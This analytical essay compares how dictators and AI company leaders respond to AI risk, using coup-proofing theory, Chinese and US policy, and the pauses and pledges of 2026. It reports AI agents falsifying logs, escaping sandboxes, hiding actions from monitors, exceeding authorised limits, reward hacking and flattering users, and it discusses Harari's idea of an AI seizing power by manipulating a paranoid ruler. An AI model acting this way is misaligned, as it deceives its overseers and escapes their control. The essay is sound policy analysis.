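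In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can safely arm the general. Coups happen when the ruler overestimates the enemy and hands over a large army, but the general knows the danger is small. McMahon and Slantchev cite other research that found coups less common during wars, when both the ruler and the general can see the threat.

Saddam loosened his control over his army during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88. The army fought badly for years, then became quite effective. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses captured documents and new histories to trace the improvement to a change in Saddam's view of the threats he faced. He took a risk with his own generals because Iran had come to look more dangerous, and he stayed in power. An autocrat who thought a rival was about to build superintelligence might likewise give an AI system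 more freedom than he would in calmer times. If he had overestimated the rival's progress, he would be in more danger.

The general's reason for loyalty may not apply to an AI system. If the system were capable enough to beat both the guards and the foreign enemy, G and E would both be close to 1, and it would stay loyal only if b + c were at least 1. It would have to be almost content with its position, or have strong reasons of its own not to rebel. McMahon and Slantchev rule this out for generals, since they assume that every general would like to rule. Building an AI system that meets this condition is the alignment problem, and a ruler's experience with generals doesn't help solve it.

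Their advice to rulers does apply to AI. They argue that a ruler should appoint a competent general and give him fewer resources, rather than appoint a fool. The equivalent would be a very capable system with few computers and no connection to the outside world, which would also be much less useful in a race.

### Can a ruler coup-proof an AI?

Some of the other methods rely on human ties such as tribe, or on fear of revenge, and an AI system has neither. Quinlivan explains that Iraq's security men were loyal partly because they had taken part in the regime's crimes and could not expect mercy from its enemies. When Kurdish rebels captured one prison, none of its 300 defenders survived.

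Setting guards to watch each other is the most promising method to copy. A ruler could buy AI systems from different makers and have each check the others' work. But rival security chiefs inform on each other because they compete for the ruler's favour, and AI systems might have no such reason. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nobody had told those agents to police each other, so the case proves little about agents that have that job, but it does suggest that a ruler shouldn't assume AI systems will distrust each other.

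A dictator who fears his generals has a reason to fear AI, but also a reason to want it to replace them. In Syria, the Asad family belongs to a religious minority, the Alawites. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man in his twenties and thirties joined the security forces, there would still be fewer than 14 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order by force can take as many as 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. Rulers who trust few people therefore have to arm others whom they trust less. AI surveillance and armed drones would let them manage with fewer people.

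### Harari on the dictator and the machine

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues both sides of this question in *Nexus* (2024). In an interview about the book, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from subordinates, who overthrew them or turned them into puppets. He says a dictator who gives AI too much power could become its puppet, and that no dictator wants to build a thing that is stronger than he is and that he can't control. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* describes this risk as an alignment problem for the autocrat, since a surveillance system strong enough to control everyone could sometimes act against his interests.

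Harari also thinks dictatorships are much easier for an AI to take over. An AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In a passage from the book that Newwz Space reposted, he writes that an AI could seize power most easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and left much of the government to Sejanus, the commander of his guard. Sejanus controlled much of what reached the emperor until Tiberius had him killed.

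The two arguments are compatible because one is about how much a dictator wants to keep control and the other is about how easily he could lose it. A single ruler could be more frightened than any elected leader and still be in more danger. Harari's second argument depends on the ruler trusting the system, which Harari called the only missing ingredient in a talk. A ruler who trusts nobody may be hard to win over, but he may also trust a machine more than his ministers because he sees no ambitions in it.

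The contrast with democracies is also weaker in some areas than Harari suggests. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. An AI system could also take over a company's data centres before Congress or a court knew anything was wrong.

### Who tells the ruler bad news?

A dictator can act on a danger only if he hears about it, and people around dictators have good reason to tell them what they want to hear. In 1958 Mao's government demanded record harvests, and local officials inflated their figures to match. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, which Chinese statisticians later revised to 200 million. The state took grain from the villages based on the false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in 1959,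 Mao dismissed him.

Coup-proofing can reduce this problem when the bad news is about disloyalty, since rival agencies gain by exposing each other's friends. It probably makes it worse when the news is technical. Quinlivan quotes an observer who said that Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself, and that perhaps three or four security chiefs were allowed to ring him. An engineer in such a state who thought the ruler's favourite AI project was unsafe would have to persuade one of those chiefs to risk annoying the ruler by passing on the warning.

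An AI adviser may also flatter a ruler. Developers have found that models trained on people's approval tend to agree with their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it praised users too readily. A ruler who asked such a system whether it was safe would probably get a reassuring answer, whether or not it had aims of its own.

Elected presidents and company founders also attract flatterers, but they cannot silence everyone else as easily as an autocrat can. Journalists, courts, competitors and former employees can warn them and the public that something is wrong, so these leaders at least hear the warnings, though they can still ignore them.

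### What the Chinese authorities have said and required

China is the obvious test case, since Hinton based his argument on the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its first list of AI risks and remedies, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. A second version followed a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, guided the work, and experts from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part.

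The second version treats loss of control much more seriously. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix puts it first in a list of principles, which says that people must keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, though Hinton's objections to an emergency off-button would also apply to these. The official English text, reprinted by the Beijing research centre Tsinghua CISS, refers to preventing uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new aim of keeping the technology under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

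Xi Jinping had spoken in similar terms before his 2026 warnings. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that AI brought risks unlike any before, and called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" is ambiguous, because Chinese officials also use it for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers and for media that the party can censor.

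None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer find that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. The 2023 rules on public chatbots, for example, require their output to reflect "core socialist values". The party seems to have first regulated criticism of itself, which it already knew to be dangerous to its rule. This caution is self-interested, but it does little to stop an AI takeover, because a chatbot that never mentions the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre could still be misaligned.

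Still, there are reasons to take the official concern seriously. The drafters released the second version of the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before the United Nations General Assembly, where Beijing could have presented it if it were mainly diplomacy. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards to implement it, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

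But a binding standard on loss of control would need to define the term, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and actions. In their account, the party fears that AI could escape its control, but it also worries about its hold on information and AI's effects on work and education. It also hopes that AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population.

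### What Washington has said and required

Donald Trump's public position is nearly the opposite of Xi's. He dismissed AI warnings as a conspiracy in September 2026, and he has said that the priority is to beat China, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 did call for research into how to understand and control AI systems, but it does not bind companies.

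A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and to report serious safety incidents. It took effect even though Trump had signed an order the month before directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. So a US president who plays down the danger does not decide AI policy alone, and one who was terrified of it would still need Congress for most permanent rules.

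This makes it hard to say whether China or the United States is more careful. Beijing has expressed more concern about loss of control, but the clearest binding rule on it comes from an American state government rather than from Washington.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because American policy already required human control and no ruler wants to hand that decision to anyone else, let alone a machine. The agreement had no provision for inspection, and little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

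Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that the aim was mainly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which is a concern about misuse. The two countries then held talks that the Chinese side called candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and the leaders met again in late September. The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

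InfoCom pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the current relationship might not allow much more than such limited results. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and Trump does not want to share the American lead.

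Bessent said the dialogue had begun by November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Hinton hoped rivals would share this kind of knowledge. The announced terms do not require either government to delay a system that fails a test.

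Trump approved this dialogue in the same month that he dismissed the warnings. He may privately be more worried than he admits, or he may have wanted a successful summit and found the dialogue easy to agree to. Either way, an autocrat and an elected president with very different public views accepted the same small precautions.

### How long each leader expects to last

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory has reason to treat it better than one who robs it and moves on. The settled bandit taxes his subjects every year, so he gains when they prosper. A ruler who takes a third of the national income also loses about a third of whatever an AI accident costs the economy. A company loses only customers, reputation and whatever a court makes it pay. So a secure autocrat may have a stronger selfish reason than a company to prevent accidents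 that hurt other people, at least if those people pay him taxes.

Olson's argument holds only while the ruler expects to stay in power long enough to benefit. A dictator who thinks he may fall within the year gains by seizing what he can now and has little reason to wait for safer AI, as in the earlier calculation about a ruler in danger of a coup. Dictators are also often wrong about how secure they are. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania was still giving speeches from a balcony four days before soldiers shot him in December 1989.

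Even a ruler who is secure in power has fewer years to lose as he ages. Putin and Xi were both 72 in September 2025, when a microphone in Beijing picked up their talk of living to 150. They were making small talk on the way to a parade, and neither mentioned AI. But in the simplest model, without discounting, a 72-year-old with 13 years left who thought that only superintelligence could get him to 150 would accept a risk of up to 83% of it killing him (1 − 13/78).

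Evidence on whether older leaders take more risks is mixed. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam reported in 2005 that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, though the pattern varied with the type of government. Most such disputes endanger soldiers rather than the leader, so they are weak evidence of how willing an old ruler would be to risk his own life.

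Elected leaders have short terms, which gives those who want credit for launching an AI system a reason to hurry. If safety work cut a 20% risk by a tenth each year, a president with two years left would still face a risk of about 16% at the end of the term. But a president who leaves the decision to a successor loses only the credit. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in 2010 that leaders make concessions more easily when losing office is not a disaster for them, and that this helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other. An elected leader can come second in an AI race and retire safely. A dictator who comes second may fear that his own officers will remove him for it, which makes the rival's success look much worse to him.

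Chief executives answer to investors, who often want results sooner than voters do. In a survey of 401 financial executives published in 2005, about 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing is also easy to cut, because its benefit seldom shows in the next quarter's figures. Some founders escape this pressure by holding most of the votes in their company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. They can be more patient, but nobody can dismiss them if they are reckless.

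### Do groups decide more carefully than one person?

A board, a parliament or a party committee might be safer than a single ruler. A 2012 study by the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that civilian dictatorships where other members of the elite could punish the leader were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts. Dictatorships dominated by one man started more, and so did military juntas, so sharing power helped only when the people sharing it were mostly civilians. By this measure, China may have become less cautious. Its leaders shared power for most of the period after Mao, but Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has filled the top posts with his allies.

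Discussion can make a group less careful. Psychologists found in the 1960s that groups were often bolder after a discussion than their members had been before it, and later work showed that discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already lean. A board of AI enthusiasts might leave a meeting more confident than when it entered.

Time and real disagreement seem to make leaders more careful. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured an air strike. After nearly a week of argument, he chose the blockade. That May, the Soviet leadership had approved Khrushchev's plan to put the missiles in Cuba. Anastas Mikoyan, one of his oldest colleagues, raised doubts but went along with it. Both leaders consulted a group, but Khrushchev's colleagues depended on him for their careers and had seen what happened to people who opposed a Soviet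 leader.

The earlier example of five AI projects shows how much independent estimates can help. One leader whose estimate of a 20% risk can be off by ten points in either direction has a 16% chance of wrongly launching. If launching required the consent of five people who had each made their own estimate, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. If all five relied on the same briefing from the same engineers, it would return to 16% (arithmetic). Company boards usually get their information from the executives they supervise, and an autocrat's council gets it from people who fear him. Legislators can call outside witnesses, but they meet in public and take months, so a government or company in a close race has a strong reason to decide before they do.

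## What have those in charge of AI done when warned?

In 2025 and 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies all faced much the same warnings. Researchers they respected told them that AI might escape human control, and in the summer of 2026 some of their systems broke into other organisations' computers. They were also competing in the same market. If self-interest made every leader equally careful, we would expect them to have responded in roughly the same way.

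### What the leaders say the risk is

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He didn't say how much of that was extinction, and the figure could include misuse. In January 2026 he warned of "real danger" in a long essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of going bad. Four months later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%.

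Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it too, as did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that putting a number on the risk would imply a precision nobody has, but that it was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

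Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said the least. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns but wrote mostly about what people could do with it.

### Why they go on building

Taken literally, Amodei's 25% is a higher risk than the one in six of Russian roulette. He might be willing to accept a risk that high. If the only options were to launch now or never, a selfish person would accept a 25% risk as long as success added at least a third to their remaining life.

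But his other statements don't fit that explanation well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce" the danger. A man of his age, 43, has about a 0.25% chance of dying each year. If each year of alignment work halved the risk from AI, then by Binder's rule a selfish leader of that age with no rivals should wait until the risk fell to 0.5%. By the same rule, launching at 25% would make sense only if a year of safety work cut the risk by less than 1% of its current level. Anthropic hasn't launched a system that could kill everyone, and a selfish leader might build one quickly and then test it for a long time. Still, Amodei's beliefs about safety research give him a strong selfish reason to wait, and he needs some other reason to hurry.

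A selfish leader might still build because of rivals. The 25% chance of disaster covers the whole industry, but such a leader should care about how much their own company changes it. If the chance were 27% without Anthropic and 25% with it, Amodei would make himself safer by building. He says he believes something close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that he founded the company to lower the overall risk, partly by getting competitors to copy its safety methods. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that a company at the front also speeds up everyone else.

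Several AI leaders have reasoned that they should build the technology themselves because they would be more careful than their rivals, but they can't all be the most careful. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with the technology, Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each new company added competition and left the others less time to build carefully.

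The figures may also not be meant as odds. In the second essay, Amodei writes that he thinks the risk depends on what developers choose to do, and that good choices can make it very small. He says he never accepted that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, his 25% was partly a guess about how well people would behave. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

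The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that safe building is possible, and doesn't explain why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. This is a serious weakness in the promise, because the promise takes effect only when the company's leaders change their minds, and people who have spent years on a project tend to be the last to conclude that it can't work.

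### What became of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some of its training, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks and that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September.

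The second pause started on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped the training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October.

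The public learned of the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported further weaknesses from their review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

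These pauses show that a company in a close race will stop training for a while. In the race models, a selfish leader certain that the rival would launch anyway might not have paused at all. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The repairs it described were mostly to the sandboxes and the monitoring, and better sandboxes make it harder for a model to escape without making it less inclined to try.

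OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It did so because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By 19 November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*), so the loss came to some weeks of sales.

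### Anthropic's pledges and delays

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is roughly how a leader who fears both AI and losing behaves in the race models. The change withdrew the promise in the situation where outsiders most needed it, since a company with a long lead would lose little by pausing anyway.

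OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

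Anthropic has nevertheless delayed some of its work on its own. Amodei wrote on X in October that it had held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The main fear was that hackers would misuse the model. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests.

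On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate on the pace of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, giving evaluators access. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

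At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would not begin pretraining its next model until January, at least six weeks later than it had planned. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

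Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every such company wait 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay matters a good deal commercially, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It does much less for safety. If a 25% risk fell by a tenth each year, six weeks would lower it to 24.7%, and if it halved each year, to 23.1% (arithmetic). Amodei himself asks for a year or two.

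Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to begin. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic released new versions of its best models on 9 November. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already described the delay as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the company probably did move the date. The description of the delay as a risk also suggests that it did cost something.

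### Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Musk responded to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right", Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product prevents misuse by customers but does little against a misaligned system that escapes from inside the company. OpenAI's agents caused their trouble during testing and training.

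Altman agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit independent evaluators. Both companies have since let some in, but Zvi thinks neither gives them an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also supported Amodei's proposal. Washington and Beijing both rejected the slowdown.

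Zuckerberg disagreed with the others. He suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. His position is coherent, since a company can fix its own product without asking competitors to wait. According to Zvi's *AI #190*, Meta released a model called Muse Wonder in October, but it isn't clear whether this was the delayed model.

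What these leaders say about the risk is a poor predictor of what they do. Musk expected research to continue, though his figure is nearly as high as Amodei's. Zuckerberg sounds the least worried but says he delayed a model.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own employees. Amodei's first essay links to an employees' letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for slower AI development. Days before the essay appeared, Anthropic researchers had said publicly that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned.

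On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Leaders who disagreed about whether to slow down all signed it, so it is better evidence that they would accept easy precautions than that they would accept burdensome ones.

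### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The most detailed comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, still the latest at the start of December, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, "existential safety", covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy, the controls it uses to detect and prevent misalignment in its internal systems, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

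| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, although Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other company head. They thought the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more responsible in public than their companies' conduct justified. The six companies that failed on existential safety are from the United States, China and France.

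The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute couldn't verify their claims, and it acknowledges that a secretive company is hard to tell from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and the four that didn't were all among the five lowest-ranked. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. They saw evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't account for the pauses of the summer and autumn.

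The institute is also an advocate that has called for a ban on superintelligence, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its fears. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to adapt, because customers can then add the safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for some indicators but weaker for existential safety, because a customer's controls would come too late if a system escaped during training.

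The reviewers applied the same standards to all nine companies, and it would take a very large bias to produce the whole gap between Anthropic and xAI. But the top three may simply rank highest because they are the biggest and have the most staff to write safety documents, and a harsher panel might have failed everybody.

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a tracker comparing AI models. It includes a test of reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%. The figure was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

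OpenAI's low figure is encouraging after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but we can't tell whether it is an improvement without a result for the cancelled model. Google's models came first in another test, of whether an attacker's hidden instructions could take them over, so no company is careful or careless about everything. Gray Swan, whose co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings, but it would still be good for someone else to repeat them.

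If self-interest made all leaders equally careful, differences this large would be surprising. Differing skill could explain some of them, since a frightened leader with weak engineers may still produce a badly behaved model, but it can't easily explain a company's failure to publish a safety plan.

### How much do they spend on safety?

The share of its budget a company spends on safety would measure its leader's fear better than any statement, but no reliable figure exists. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public, but he doesn't say how much. In 2023 a group of researchers including Hinton asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

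OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team.

Even an audited figure would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same work as safety or as product development. Anthropic's staff transfers are slightly more informative. The company took people mainly from the teams that train and run its models, so it gave up progress as well as the money it spent on salaries. If, for illustration, it had 4,000 employees, 150 transfers would be a little under 4% of them.

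### Other reasons to be careful

None of these precautions shows that a leader was afraid of dying. Executives have plenty of other reasons to hold back a model.

The law is one reason for caution. People have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and any organisation that OpenAI's agents entered might be able to claim damages. Governments have also forced companies to take some precautions. In June the American Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government asked it to, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies published fuller safety plans as deadlines under American and European law approached.

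Share sales give leaders a less obvious reason to appear careful, since a reputation for care could attract investors and customers. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Alberto mentions the suspicion that the first essay was a "marketing ploy" before the sale, and Quartz thought his January essay also read partly as an attempt to position the company.

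But investors also dislike delays, which is why Anthropic had to warn them about this one. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the second essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. If they had seen a six-week delay as a serious setback, though, the shares would probably have fallen.

Amodei openly describes competition for staff as another commercial motive. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Only a few thousand people in the world can do this work, so their opinions matter to every leader, though less to one who thinks they can be replaced. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers without, in Zvi's view, a good explanation.

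These motives are very hard to tell apart from fear for one's life, because they usually lead to the same actions. Suppose someone thinks a leader is equally likely to fear death or to care only about his company. A leader who fears death would pause after a serious incident 90% of the time, and one who cares only about his company would pause 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing a pause should then raise the chance that he fears death from 50% to just 53%.

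Better evidence would be a company sacrificing something to be cautious about a system the public can't see, with no scandal to explain the choice. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, since no incident prompted it and it concerned a model that didn't exist yet. But the company announced the delay in an essay, and one of the delay's two stated purposes was to stop thieves from copying the company's most valuable property. OpenAI's September pause also covered internal work, but it came two months after a scandal the company badly wanted to avoid repeating.

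A ruler who controls the courts and can forbid scientists to leave would feel almost none of these pressures, so we can't use the caution of American companies in 2026 to predict how careful he would be.

### Warnings from systems too weak to kill anyone

No AI system of 2026 could have killed or deposed the person in charge of it. Amodei points out that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worried about what a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do. The leaders were therefore responding to evidence of a future danger.

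This evidence can support either side. A leader who shrugs off a hacked website might be terrified enough to stop at once if a system could plausibly take over his company, since nearly everyone is calmer about distant dangers. But the pauses of 2026 required leaders to give up little compared with what stopping would require near the end of the race. Someone who will wait 11 days or six weeks now might not wait at all if stopping might mean losing to a rival for good.

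The year's trend is inconclusive. Companies weakened their promises in the first half of 2026 as their models became more capable, then slowed some of their work in the second half after the incidents. This could mean leaders become more careful once a danger is visible. If so, their caution depends on getting warnings they can survive, but a more capable system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

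The five best-known leaders are also very similar. They all became rich through technology companies, they draw on the same small group of researchers, and they know that the others read the same incident reports. They still disagreed about whether to slow down and ended up with very different safety records. A general or a party leader in charge of the same technology would probably differ from them more than they differ from each other.
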